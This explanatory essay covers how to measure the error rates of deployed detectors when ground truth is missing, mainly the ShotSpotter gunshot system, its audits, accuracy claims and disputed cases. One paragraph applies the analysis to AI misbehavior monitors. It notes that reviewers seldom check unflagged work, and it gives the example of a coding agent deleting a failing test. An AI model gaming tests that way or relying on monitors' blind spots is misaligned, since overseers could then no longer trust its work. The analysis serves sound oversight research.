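# Measuring the errors of deployed detectors when the truth is hidden or disputed: gunshot detection and AI misbehavior monitors

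## What must be known to measure a detector's error rate?

A detector is any system that sorts events into those to report and those to ignore, such as a smoke alarm, a spam filter, or a radiologist reading mammograms. All detectors sometimes report events they should ignore and miss events they should report. In a laboratory, testers can count both kinds of mistake because they create the events and know which ones the detector should report. Once the detector is in service, its operators see what it reported, sometimes learn whether a report was right, and seldom find out what it missed.

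City gunshot detection is a well-documented case. Microphones cover whole neighborhoods, and when software and a human reviewer judge that a sound was gunfire, the police get a location within about a minute. The market leader in the United States is ShotSpotter, which is used in more than 180 cities and made by SoundThinking, a company also called ShotSpotter until 2023. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* gives an accuracy of 97 percent, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after only about 9 percent of alerts. Both figures could be arithmetically correct because they measure different things. Following a single bang through the system shows what each could be measuring.

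### From the bang to the disposition code

Suppose someone fires a pistol on a street corner. The muzzle blast spreads in all directions at about 343 meters per second and reaches several sensors, ordinary microphones mounted high above the street. *Police Technology*, from the Illinois state criminal-justice agency ICJIA, puts the usual density at 15 to 20 sensors per square mile.

Differences in the time a bang reaches each sensor show where the shot was fired. If the bang reaches sensor A half a second before sensor B, the shooter must have stood about 170 meters nearer to A than to B. The points on a map that satisfy this condition form a hyperbola. A third sensor supplies a second hyperbola, and the shot came from where the two cross. Locating a shot takes at least three sensors because there are three unknowns, the two map coordinates and the moment of firing. *Precision and accuracy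 of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), by Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, all company employees, explains that three sensors sometimes leave two possible locations. An extra sensor then shows which one is correct.

In a city, much of the sound reaches the microphones as echoes off walls, late and from the wrong direction. The software therefore searches for the largest set of pulses whose arrival times all fit one source and roughly straight paths. Echoes rarely fit this pattern because they take a different detour to each microphone.

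A sound goes to a reviewer only after at least three sensors have registered it, according to the New York City Police Department (NYPD) in *ShotSpotter* (2026), its public policy on the system. This requirement filters out many firecrackers and backfiring cars, which tend not to carry as far as gunfire. Mares, Murphy and Maier note in *FY21 - SPI ShotSpotter Expansion Evaluation*, a study of St. Louis, that the requirement also makes the system more conservative, and that the system already has trouble detecting a gun fired inside a car or under a porch.

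Software then classifies the sound, and a short recording goes to a reviewer at the company's Incident Review Center. The reviewer listens, looks at the waveform and decides, with a target of under 60 seconds. In New York, the average time from sound to alert was 43 seconds in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. Under a confidential company manual obtained by the Associated Press (AP), reviewers should weigh the cadence of the sound, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they feel "100% certainty". AP reported that reviewers have broad discretion to overrule the software.

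The human reviewer is part of the detector, so the reviewer's mistakes count as detector errors. Durham, North Carolina, tried ShotSpotter for a year over three square miles. Cook and Soliman (2024), in *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, found three shootings with injuries that produced no alert because a reviewer wrongly decided that the sound was not a gunshot. An accuracy figure for the software alone would have left out these misses.

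If the reviewer accepts the sound as gunfire, the police receive an alert with the location, the number of shots and any sign of several shooters or automatic fire. In New York, an employee enters the job in the dispatch system by hand and a dispatcher assigns a patrol car. Officers there arrived about four and a half minutes after the sound, based on the sum of the Comptroller's averages for June 2023. Officers look for victims, shell casings, bullet holes, cameras and witnesses. In Durham, officers typically stayed for about ten minutes.

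Officers then report a disposition, the outcome code for the call. In Chicago an alert gets a criminal code if the officers found evidence of a crime and a "miscellaneous incident" code if they did not. Officers gave the code 19-P, "Other Police Service", to 70.5 percent of the alerts that had a disposition. This code does not distinguish a real gunshot that left no trace from a firework. New York has three categories: confirmed (evidence of a shooting), unconfirmed (no evidence either way) and unfounded (the police concluded that there was no shooting).

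### Four outcomes and three rates

Each bang belongs in one of four boxes. A gunshot that leads to an alert is a true positive, and a gunshot that does not is a false negative, or miss. A harmless bang that leads to an alert is a false positive. A harmless bang that the system ignores is a true negative. Three fractions built from these boxes do most of the work in any argument about accuracy:

- **Precision** = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives), the share of alerts that are correct.
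- **Recall** = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives), the share of gunshots that lead to an alert.
- **False positive rate** = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives), the share of harmless bangs that lead to an alert.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alerts that are wrong. The false positive rate is the share of all the harmless bangs in the city that trigger an alert, so a rate of 2 percent does not mean that 2 percent of alerts are wrong. SoundThinking adds to the confusion by using "false positive rate" for a different quantity, which is based on the errors its police customers report and which it puts below 0.5 percent.

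How many of the boxes can a city fill? Durham is a good place to try, because police there sent officers to every report of gunfire in the trial area, whether it came from the system or from a resident. Cook and Soliman's counts for the year can be arranged like this:

| How the police learned of it | Evidence of a shooting | No evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, with or without a 911 call | 169 | 870 |
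| 911 call only | 113 | 295 |
| Neither | no record | no record |

The 169 alerts are true positives, except for any that were matched to an old shell casing. The 113 are gunshots that the system missed, though some were of a kind it does not claim to detect. The 870 alerts are a mixture of false positives and real shots that left no evidence, in unknown proportions. The 295 are a similar mixture of missed gunfire and fireworks that callers mistook for gunfire. So at least 16 percent of Durham's 1,039 alerts were correct, but Cook and Soliman write that they have "no way to estimate" how many were wrong.

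The bottom row, which holds the gunshots that produced neither an alert nor a call and nearly all the true negatives, is even emptier. Police departments don't send cars to sounds that their detectors ignored. The company does have records of some of these sounds. *Gunshot Detection*, a guide for police departments (Mares, 2022), includes a flowchart with a box for sounds that are "recorded but not dispatched", and most of what the sensors pick up in New York falls into that category. But the only labels on those recordings come from the software or the reviewer, whose accuracy is what is being tested.

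There is also no natural way to count the harmless bangs in a city. Somebody has to decide whether to include a slammed door, or a bang that reached only one microphone. If slammed doors are included, the false positive rate falls almost to zero, but the number of patrol cars sent to false alarms stays the same.

### Why precision depends on the neighborhood

Precision depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the fraction of the bangs examined that are gunshots. In this invented example, a detector examines 10,000 bangs in each of three places, with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent in all three.

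| Gunshots among 10,000 bangs | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 20 | 18 | 200 | 8% |

The number of false alerts barely changes from row to row, because most bangs are harmless in the first row and nearly all are in the others. Precision falls because there are fewer real gunshots. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision is *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Equivalently, the odds that an alert is right are the odds that any given bang is a gunshot, multiplied by *r*/*f*. Here *r*/*f* is 45, so an alert multiplies the odds of gunfire by 45. That gives an alert about a 92% chance of being right if the odds start at 1 to 4, but only about 8% if they start at 1 to 499.

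A city that uses another city's precision figure is therefore assuming that the two cities have the same base rate. Low precision alone does not show that a detector is bad at telling gunshots from fireworks.

New York's records contain a pattern similar to the one in the invented table. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defenders' office that wants the city to drop the system, analyzed nine years of police data. Alerts rise by 200 to 250 percent around July 4 and by 175 to 375 percent around New Year's Eve, and the share that police confirm drops. Fireworks would produce this pattern by lowering the base rate, but the lower base rate is probably not the whole explanation. The invented example holds the false positive rate and the thoroughness of police searches constant, and in a real city both vary. Fireworks are harder to tell from gunfire than most bangs are, so the false positive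 rate may well rise on those nights, and busy officers may search less thoroughly.

### Evidence in place of truth

These calculations assume that someone can classify each bang correctly. The ground truth is what really happened. Because a city doesn't have that, it labels each case using a reference standard, which is the evidence or procedure that takes the place of the truth. For gunshot detection, the reference standard is usually a police search, and cities disagree on what the search has to find.

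In New York, an alert counts as confirmed if officers find casings, video, a victim or a witness, or if somebody called 911 to report a shooting. In Durham, the investigating officers have to find evidence and file a crime report. Of Durham's 870 unconfirmed alerts, 118 also had a 911 call. New York's rule would count those as confirmed, which would raise Durham's confirmation rate from 16 percent to 28 percent with no change in the microphones, the sounds or the searches. Neither rule is obviously better, because a 911 call is some evidence of gunfire, but a firework that fooled the detector may also have fooled the caller. The Chicago Office of Inspector General uses "confirmed" for alerts that the company's own reviewer has approved, so all 50,176 alerts in its study were confirmed before any officer arrived.

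A reference standard can fail to establish the truth because the evidence is gone, nobody looked, or people disagree about what counts as the event. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

Evidence of gunfire can disappear within minutes. Mares notes that if the noise has stopped and someone has picked up the casings before the police arrive, the source of the sound may never be known. A longer search would not help. The audio survives, but the reviewer has already judged it.

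Missed gunfire mostly goes uncounted because nobody looks for it. New York's sensors store 24 hours of sound and then record over it. Company staff can search that audio for a missed gunshot, but only if someone gives them evidence that there was one, so a shot that hits nobody and prompts no call starts no search. In Chicago, officers were sent to 8,346 alerts for which the database does not show what they found. Money and better record-keeping could close some of these gaps.

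A detector's error rate also depends on what counts as an event and what counts as a miss. In Durham, 26 shootings that wounded or killed someone produced no alert. Cook and Soliman attributed eight of these to system failures: three reviewer errors, four cases with no signal and one alert with the wrong location. Some of the other 18 took place indoors or in vehicles, where the company does not promise detection. Those are misses if the question is whether the system alerted police to the shooting, but not if it is whether the product met its specification. The number of events also depends on how alerts are grouped. The system issues a new alert after a pause of a few seconds, so one gunfight can generate several. In St. Louis, Mares and colleagues merged alerts that fell within five minutes and 500 feet of each other, which reduced 68,000 alerts to about 55,000 incidents. A wider window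 would have produced fewer incidents and changed every rate with incidents in the denominator.

An AI misbehavior monitor is a detector that reads an AI system's actions, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity and flags suspected misbehavior for review. Reviewers can check each flag, but they can hardly check the far larger amount of work that the monitor didn't flag, and the logs may not show why the system acted as it did. Even with a complete log, two reviewers can agree that a coding agent deleted a failing test but disagree about whether it was cheating or tidying up. If serious misbehavior is rare, a monitor with a very low false positive rate can still produce mostly false flags.

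## Where does the 97 percent figure come from, and who rules on errors?

The company calculates the 97 percent figure by subtracting the errors that customers report and the company accepts. A police department that thinks the system has made a mistake can tell the company, which opens a ticket, reviews the incident and rules on whether there was an error. An alert that draws no complaint counts as correct. ShotSpotter (2021), replying to a critical article in Vice, described its alerts as "97% accurate based on customers reporting back to the company".

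### What the auditors checked

In 2021 the company hired Edgeworth Analytics, the sister company of an economics firm that works on litigation, to audit the figure. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers 672,496 alerts: 146,804 in 2019, 233,966 in 2020 and 291,726 in 2021. It gives an accuracy of 97.69 percent. Clients later said there was no gunfire in 0.36 percent of the alerts, or about 2,400.

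The auditors worked from the company's records. They asked for the number of alerts at each location, the errors clients had alleged, the company's ruling on each, and samples of the monthly scorecards it sends to clients. The company sorts the errors it accepts into four kinds. A "false positive" is an alert without gunfire. A "false negative" is gunfire that the sensors picked up but that produced no alert. A "missed" incident is gunfire that the system did not detect, and a "mislocated" one is an alert more than 25 meters from the shot. The company can also reject an allegation because it thinks the client is mistaken or because it does not claim to detect that kind of shot, such as shots fired indoors, outside the coverage area or from very small-caliber guns.

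Edgeworth Analytics validated the data by comparing the scorecards with the underlying records. ShotSpotter had produced both, so a match shows that it added up its own rulings correctly. Edgeworth did not rule on any incident itself, and it does not report how many allegations ShotSpotter rejected.

About 12,000 of the alerts went to accounts from which the company expected no feedback, including new clients, pilot programs and departments that had ended their service. The headline figure includes these alerts, and the counting rule treats them as successes even though nobody was going to check them. Leaving them out lowers the figure only to 97.66 percent.

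About five out of six accepted errors were gunshots that the system missed, dismissed or put in the wrong place. Errors of all kinds come to 2.31 percent, and false positives to only 0.36 percent. The system may send few false alerts, but police are also much better placed to notice a miss. When they learn of a missed shooting, a victim or a caller has already given them evidence of it. When a firework triggers an alert, officers find an empty street, and they can hardly report a false positive unless something shows that there was no gunfire.

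For a false alert to lower the accuracy figure, police have to recognize it, somebody has to report it, and the company has to agree. As an equation:

share of alerts counted as false = share really false × fraction of those that police recognize and report and the company accepts

A tally of false alerts equal to 0.36 percent of all alerts could mean that 0.36 percent are false and every one is counted, or that 36 percent are false and only one in a hundred of those is counted.

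Evidence from New York suggests that many do get lost. In June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller, police classed 47 of 940 alerts as unfounded. That is 5 percent, about fourteen times the share in the company's national count, and it includes only the false alerts that officers recognized. The figure covers one month in one city, after the audit period, and the company might have disputed some of the 47. Still, unless New York is very unusual, the two numbers measure different things.

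The company calls its 0.36 percent a false positive rate, but it divides by the number of alerts rather than the number of harmless bangs. ShotSpotter (2021), a public FAQ, makes this clear by putting the rate at under 0.5 percent "of all reported gunfire incidents". Statisticians call the share of alerts that are wrong the false discovery rate, which equals 1 minus precision. The company's figure is at best a lower bound on that rate, because it counts only the false alerts that somebody reported.

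Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) repeated the analysis with another year of data and found 97.63 percent accuracy in 2022, with false positives again at 0.36 percent. The similar results may reflect steady accuracy, but we would also expect them if police departments' reporting habits stayed the same.

### Would under-reporting show up?

Clients that seldom complain would make the system look more accurate than it is, so the auditors tested for this in two ways. They first removed the clients below the 5th percentile of reporting intensity, and then those below the 10th. With the no-feedback accounts left out, accuracy fell from 97.39 percent to 97.03 and then 96.65 for 2019, and from 97.79 to 97.41 and then 97.26 for 2021. In the second test, they put these clients back, raised their reporting to the level of the client at the 5th or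 10th percentile, and assumed that every additional complaint was a real error. Accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point. Edgeworth Analytics concluded that the figure does not appear to be sensitive to how readily clients report errors.

The accuracy figure can pass both tests and still be far too high if cities report few of their false alerts. In a hypothetical case, ten cities receive 1,000 alerts each, and 300 in each city are false, so the true accuracy is 70 percent. Nine cities report five false alerts each, and the tenth reports none. The company counts 45 errors in 10,000 alerts, an accuracy of 99.55 percent. Removing the tenth city leaves 45 errors in 9,000 alerts, and assuming it also reported five gives 50 in 10,000. Both adjustments give an accuracy of 99.5 percent, almost the same as the company's figure.

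Both tests compare clients with one another, so they can find only a client that reports unusually few errors. They cannot detect a problem that keeps all clients from reporting, such as the empty street, which is the same in every city. The standard the auditors used to correct the rest was also very low. It was the reporting rate of a client at the 10th percentile, which reports less than about nine-tenths of the others do.

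In all three years, with or without the no-feedback accounts, accuracy was lower after the auditors removed the tenth of clients that reported least. The differences are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if the figure depends on how much clients report, and they deserve more attention than the auditors gave them. Publishing the accuracy among the tenth of clients that report most would have been more informative. Even that wouldn't show whether reporting affects the figure, because a city may complain a lot precisely because its system works badly.

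Campaign Zero, a police-reform group that wants cities to drop the system, says that Chicago, a very large client, reported no false positives to SoundThinking for six months in 2021. The company's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* marks the group's criticism of the audit "Not true". It argues that agencies normally report errors but do not confirm correct alerts, and that their contracts give them a financial reason to report mistakes. It does not address the Chicago example. The same document responds to the objection that some alerts are not gunfire by asserting that "virtually every ShotSpotter alert actually is a gunshot", and it cites the 97 percent figure as proof. That argument is circular, because the figure already counts every alert without an accepted complaint as a gunshot.

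### Nine alerts for every known miss

New York's contract has a formula of its own. It obliges the company to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire from ordinary ammunition above .25 caliber, fired without a silencer, and to place it within 25 meters. The New York City Comptroller sets out how the two sides calculate the score:

performance = published ÷ (published + missed + false negatives)

"Published" is the company's word for alerts. The company supplies the number of alerts, and the police supply the other two numbers, based on shootings they learn about through 911 calls or patrols.

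In Manhattan in January 2022 there were 102 alerts, 18 missed incidents and 2 false negatives. The score was 102/122, or 84 percent, short of the 90 percent target, which requires at least nine alerts, of any kind, for every miss the police know about. If the system had also sent the police 100 alerts for fireworks that month, the score would have been 202/222, or 91 percent, and the company would have passed. The system would have detected no more gunfire, and officers would have made 100 unnecessary trips. Even 78 false alerts would have been enough, since 180/200 is exactly 90 percent.

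The score would equal recall if every alert were gunfire and the police knew of every miss. If only half of Manhattan's 102 alerts were gunfire, recall that month was at most 51/71, or 72 percent. If a fifth were, it was at most about 50 percent. These are upper limits because they leave out unreported misses, and by the company's own account there should be many. In a letter answering the audit, SoundThinking (2024) cites a police estimate that 75 to 80 percent of shots-fired incidents in New York never reach 911. If that held for the shots the system missed, 20 known misses would imply 80 to 100 actual misses, and the score would drop to between 50 and 56 percent even with every alert taken as correct. This calculation is crude because the police are much more likely to learn of a shooting that leaves a victim than one that doesn't. But if most gunfire goes unreported, it is hard to argue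 that a score built on reported misses measures how much gunfire the system catches.

Manhattan scored below 90 percent in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 through December 2022. In 2022 it did so in 8 months, with a low of 78 percent in February. The company blamed noise, dense building and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors. In the first half of 2023, all five boroughs scored above 90 percent. Better sensors would produce that result, but so would more false alerts or fewer reports of misses, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which of these happened.

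Under a clause in force since March 2022, the company owes the city a credit worth two weeks of a borough's fees if that borough scores below 90 percent in at least two months of a quarter. The auditors verified that the police had deducted credits for the second and third quarters of 2022. The credits are modest, since the city would get back eight of fifty-two weeks' fees for a borough that failed in every quarter of a year.

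Campaign Zero says that SoundThinking has no contractual liability for false alerts. The company calls this "absolutely false". It says that its contracts guarantee at least 90 percent accuracy, and that it calculates the error rate by dividing false positives plus false negatives by all alerts plus false negatives. Fees go down if accuracy falls below 90 percent, so police have an incentive to report mistakes.

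That is a different formula from the one in New York, and on paper a better one. Here are both of them on the Manhattan numbers, with all 102 original alerts taken as correct and all 20 missed or dismissed shootings counted as false negatives:

| Manhattan, January 2022 | New York formula | Company's formula, police report every false alert | Company's formula, police report none |
|---|---|---|---|
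| As recorded | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| With 100 false alerts added | 91% | 46% | 91% |

When police report no false alerts, the company's formula is the same as New York's. The liability is real, but it covers only errors that the police recognize and report. The incentive to report them is also weak, because at 97 percent accuracy a department would have to more than triple its accepted errors before it saved any money.

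SoundThinking's descriptions of its contracts are also hard to reconcile. In its reply to Campaign Zero, the company presented the 90 percent guarantee as a general term for clients, but it told the Comptroller that New York's 90 percent requirement is stricter than any other customer's. Perhaps the contracts differ in their penalties.

An accuracy figure depends on definitions as much as on formulas. The legal database Law Insider's *Accurate Location definition* reproduces one contract clause that limits "detectable gunfire" to shots fired "fully outdoors in free space" and excludes shots from doorways, vestibules, windows and vehicles. A supplier may reasonably decline to guarantee what its microphones can't hear, but every exclusion also gives the company a ground for rejecting a complaint. A resident who hears that the system is 97 percent accurate is unlikely to know that a shot from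 a doorway may not count.

### Who should test the system?

Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter*, object that the audit involved no controlled testing, such as firing a gun or popping a plastic bag at a known place and checking the system's response. Jeanna Matthews is a computer scientist at Clarkson University, and her co-authors work for TestPros, a software verification firm. They point out that the auditors had very little information about the gunshots the system missed and could not know how many false alerts the police never reported. They also cite the company's reply to a 2021 subpoena, in which a vice president stated that the company had done no live-fire testing in any Chicago district.

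They would hold the system to IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The standard grades systems from 1 to 4 by how bad an error could be and how likely it is, and asks for more thorough checks at each level. Matthews and her co-authors argue that a gunshot detector belongs with the critical systems, because its alerts send armed officers to a scene and its recordings can help to put people in prison. For level 4 the standard generally calls for testers who are independent of the developer in three respects:

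- **Technical independence.** The testers had no part in building the system. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools, or check any tools that they share with the developer.
- **Managerial independence.** A separate organization chooses what to test, how and when, and it can report its findings without the developer's approval.
- **Financial independence.** Somebody other than the developer controls the budget, so that nobody can stop an awkward test by cutting off the money.

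The Edgeworth audit meets these conditions only in part. Edgeworth's staff did not build the detector and did their own arithmetic, but the company commissioned the work, and they used its categories, data and rulings. It would be unfair to say that they broke the standard, which governs software testing, not statistical audits. A wholly independent auditor given only a list of complaints and the company's verdict on each would also have arrived at 97 percent, so the labels, too, have to come from a source other than the company.

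The police are not an ideal source for reports of the system's errors. Matthews and colleagues say police departments have a stake in the outcome because, like the developer, they want others to accept the software. A department that has defended the system before its city council may be reluctant to list its mistakes.

Chicago police found no sign of a gun crime after 45,620 of 50,176 alerts. Matthews and colleagues take this to suggest that most false positives go unreported, but the evidence doesn't fully support that, since some of those alerts may have been real shots that left no trace. The finding is still damaging, because each of the 45,620 alerts lowered the accuracy figure only if somebody in Chicago reported it as an error and the company agreed.

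*SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) criticizes the use of gunshot detection evidence in criminal trials. Brendan Max heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, so he writes as an opponent of prosecutors who use this evidence. He objects that prosecutors have used it in more than 200 trials although SoundThinking skipped the steps that developers of forensic methods are supposed to take: validation tests, verification of the algorithm and a proper analysis of error rates.

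SoundThinking rejects the charge that it has published no validation results, and cites the Edgeworth audit. It adds that 99 percent of its customers stay with it, that its evidence has survived dozens of court challenges, and that its reviewers complete two months of training in which they must identify gunfire with 99 percent accuracy. Renewals show that police departments value the service, and court rulings show that judges found the evidence admissible, but neither measures an error rate. The training score is more relevant, because a test on recordings of known origin does measure accuracy. However, SoundThinking gives only the pass mark. Without knowing which recordings the trainees heard, and how many were of fireworks echoing between buildings, nobody can tell whether reviewers would be as accurate on recordings from a Chicago street.

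The company also replies that an alert "is, itself, digital evidence that gunfire occurred". This is partly fair, because the recording exists and anybody with access can listen to it. But it doesn't work as a way to measure errors, because it makes the alert part of the proof that the alert was correct. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, and they try to keep a test's result out of the diagnosis they use to judge the test.

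### When reviewers overrule the software

A human reviewer makes the final decision behind every alert. The Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (2023) reports that, according to the company in 2021, reviewers disagreed with the software's classification about 10 percent of the time. This figure doesn't show who was right, and it combines reversals that have opposite effects. Changing "gunshot" to "firecracker" prevents a false alert if the reviewer is right and causes a miss if the reviewer is wrong, while changing "firecracker" to "gunshot" either catches a real shot or creates a false alert.

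The 90 percent agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the reviewers and the software were not independent. Until June 2022, reviewers could see the software's confidence rating. Ralph Clark, the chief executive, has also said that human feedback improves the software, so it may have learned some of the reviewers' mistakes. The company told AP that it hid the rating so that reviewers would prioritize features more closely associated with accurate judgments. Hiding it also helps in measuring errors, because agreement is stronger evidence when the reviewer hasn't seen the software's answer.

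The company added its own reviewers in 2011. Before then, it left the judgment to local dispatchers and police. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about the system, said in court in 2013 that the software sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen". An experiment could test whether the reviewers have reduced the errors. Testers would play recordings of known origin to the software alone, then to the software with a reviewer, and compare the mistakes. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, told AP that he did not know which would do better and that the company ought to find out. In his own research on voices, the human listeners all did worse than the automatic system. Tom Chittum, a company vice president, said that data from millions of reviewed incidents prove the value of human review. The data could prove this only if the incidents have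 labels from a source other than the reviewers.

When the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025) went before the city council, staff recommended renewing without competitive bids, at a cost of up to $2.65 million. One of their reasons was that the only comparable rival would send alerts based on software alone, whereas human review makes false alerts less likely. The staff report offers no measurement of how much less likely.

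The reviewers' manual has a section called "Adopting a New York State of Mind". The New York police had asked the company to stop sending alerts for "probable gunfire" and to classify each sound as gunfire or not. According to the manual, this trains reviewers to be decisive. Experts who spoke to AP worried that reviewers with less than a minute to decide and no way to express doubt will lean toward calling a sound a gunshot. The manual's demand for complete certainty should have the opposite effect. New York's formula also favors calling gunfire, since dismissing a real shot can lower the score and a false alert can only raise it. No published evidence shows which effect is stronger.

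Dropping the middle category also removed useful information. If reviewers recorded how sure they were, instead of just yes or no, an auditor could check whether sounds they called 60 percent likely to be gunfire turned out to be gunfire more often than those they called 30 percent likely.

### The prosecution of Michael Williams

The best-known dispute over a reviewer's decision began on May 31, 2020, when a bullet fatally wounded Safarian Herring in a car that his neighbor Michael Williams was driving in Chicago. The company's sensors picked up a noise, which its software classified as a firecracker with 98 percent confidence. A reviewer quickly relabeled it as a gunshot. Police arrested Williams three months later, and prosecutors charged him with murder on the theory that he had shot Herring inside the car. Williams said that somebody had fired into the car through an open window. He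 spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case in July 2021 at the request of prosecutors, who said they lacked sufficient evidence.

Williams's lawyers also alleged that the company had moved the location of the shot to fit the police's account, and Vice and other outlets repeated this unfounded charge. Associated Press' *Clarification* explains that the street address changed between the first alert and the later forensic report, while the map location and the coordinates stayed around the same intersection. The coordinates fell in a large park whose official address was about a mile away. *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations*, from the surveillance equipment trade publication IPVM, puts the shift in coordinates at about 23 meters. It adds that the reviewer changed the label from firecracker to gunshot before the police had received the alert, so the change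 can't have been a favor to them.

SoundThinking (2026) denies that it put Williams in jail. It says that the alert led to no arrest at the scene, that the arrest report did not mention the alert, and that police and prosecutors made the decisions. The company says that when it learned the case depended on a shot inside the car, it told prosecutors that the system is not designed to detect gunfire in an enclosed vehicle and that the acoustic evidence did not support their theory. It now believes that it was responsible for his release, though after the dismissal it wrote only that its forensic report "may have contributed". An AP report carried by CBS News described the audio as critical to the charge. WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reports that Chicago agreed in 2026 to pay Williams $500,000, with no finding that the city was liable. It also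 notes that the city's contract included a warning to officials not to count on the system for shots inside vehicles.

Nobody has shown that the reviewer was wrong, though critics often cite the case as a false alert. Williams and the prosecutors agreed that someone had fired a gun. If the noise was that shot, the reviewer was right and the software was wrong. In that case, the recording fits a shot from the street better than one inside a closed car. If the noise was a firecracker, the reviewer put a false alert into a murder file. Either way, the alert counts as correct in the company's accuracy figure unless the Chicago police, who were building a murder case at the time, reported it as an error.

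## What did the Chicago and New York audits measure?

The Williams case also produced an early count of what Chicago police found when they answered alerts. In May 2021, attorneys at the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law firm, filed a brief for several local nonprofits supporting Williams's request for a hearing on the system's reliability. They had analyzed the city's dispatch records from July 2019 to mid-April 2021 and found, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, that 85.6 percent of police responses to alerts led to no criminal case report. The center described these as more than 40,000 "dead-end" deployments in 21 months.

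Edgeworth, the firm that audited the 97 percent figure, also reviewed this study for the company. It objected that dispatch records cannot establish whether anyone fired a gun, since police may have nothing to write up even after real gunfire. That is correct, so an alert that the center counted as a dead end because it had no case report was not necessarily false. But Edgeworth's own audit has the opposite weakness, because it counted alerts without a complaint as accurate. Most alerts in Chicago had neither a case report nor a complaint, so the result depends largely on how an analyst counts them.

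Official auditors in Chicago and New York later went through police records in more detail, and they ran into the same difficulty.

### Where Chicago's 9 percent comes from

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined every alert that dispatchers sent officers to between January 2020 and May 2021. Of the 50,176 alerts, 4,556 (9.1 percent) ended with a disposition for a crime likely to involve a gun. Excluding the 8,346 records with no disposition raises the share to 10.9 percent (4,556 of 41,830). Confusingly, the report's summary describes the 4,556 as part of the 41,830 but gives the percentage for all 50,176.

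The lower percentage is right if none of the blank records concerned a gun crime, and the higher one is right if the blank records resemble the rest. If all 8,346 blank records concerned gun crimes, the share would be 25.7 percent, but an officer who finds a shooting victim is unlikely to leave the outcome blank.

The database also includes 8,379 alert records marked as duplicates. The office kept them because some had event numbers that matched police reports of stops, and because it wanted to count every alert that officers answered, even if several concerned one incident. The numbers of duplicates and blank dispositions are so close that they may be mostly the same records, since a dispatcher who has entered the outcome once has little reason to enter it again on the duplicate. The office does not say whether they overlap. If they do, 10.9 percent is the better estimate of the share of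 incidents that led to a gun-crime report.

Another 171 records began as alerts but were later filed under a different type of event, sometimes because officers at the scene had learned what was going on. The office left these out. Some may have been the system's clearest successes, such as an alert that turned into a report of a person shot. But even if all 171 were gun crimes, the share of all alerts would rise only to 9.4 percent.

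The choice of charges matters more. Chicago's codes classify crimes, and many don't record whether anyone fired a gun. The office picked 22 codes as likely signs of gun crime. It included every first-degree murder because the code doesn't specify the weapon, and noted that 692 of the city's 770 homicides in 2020 were fatal shootings.

It also included about 1,050 alerts that ended in charges of unlawful use or possession of a weapon or ammunition. In one of the office's case studies, officers driving to an alert stopped a speeding car and found a loaded pistol under the driver's seat. The driver was a convicted felon, and prosecutors approved a charge of unlawful use of a weapon. Finding the pistol doesn't show that the sound was a gunshot, though police may well regard the case as a success for the system.

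On the other hand, the office did not count 766 alerts that ended in a charge of criminal damage to a vehicle or other property. A bullet through a parked car could lead to that charge, and so could a brick. The effect of these choices can be worked out from the office's list of dispositions:

| Charges counted | Alerts | Share of all alerts | Share of alerts with a disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
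| Reckless firearm discharge, aggravated battery with a handgun, first-degree murder | 2,995 | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| The office's 22 codes | 4,556 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| The 22 codes plus criminal damage | 5,322 | 10.6% | 12.7% |
| Any crime | 5,504 | 11.0% | 13.2% |

The last row is the closest match to the MacArthur study. Among alerts with a disposition, 86.8 percent led to no criminal code, compared with 85.6 percent in the MacArthur study, which covered a slightly different period.

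So the figure can double depending on the definitions, but it is low under all of them. The share of alerts with a gun-crime disposition stayed between 7 and 12 percent as the monthly number of alerts grew from 1,270 in February 2020 to 4,000 in May 2021.

### What "Other Police Service" covers

Officers closed most of the remaining alerts (29,480) with the catch-all code 19-P. They filed 407 reports of stopping somebody in connection with alerts closed under that code, so 19-P doesn't necessarily mean that nothing happened.

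Officers closed another 4,987 alerts with the code for "no person can be found" and 585 with the code for "not bona fide incident", Chicago's closest equivalent to New York's "unfounded". The 585 is not a reliable count of false alerts, because an officer who found an empty corner could reasonably have picked any of the three codes, and the records do not show how officers chose. Still, it is more than three times the roughly 180 that the company's national rate of 0.36 percent would predict for this many alerts.

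The Chicago Office of Inspector General measured how often a police response produced enough evidence for a gun-crime code. It did not listen to recordings or test sensors. The rate it measured depends partly on whether the sound was gunfire, but also on how quickly officers arrived, how hard they searched, whether the shooter left anything behind and what officers reported to the dispatcher. The 9.1 percent is therefore not the system's precision, although critics often quote it as if it were.

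The office called its report descriptive, made no recommendations and treated the system's value as a question of costs and benefits. It concluded that the available data did not clearly show that the system was worth having for law enforcement, and that poor record-keeping might make a well-informed judgment impossible.

### Stops near alerts, and stops because of them

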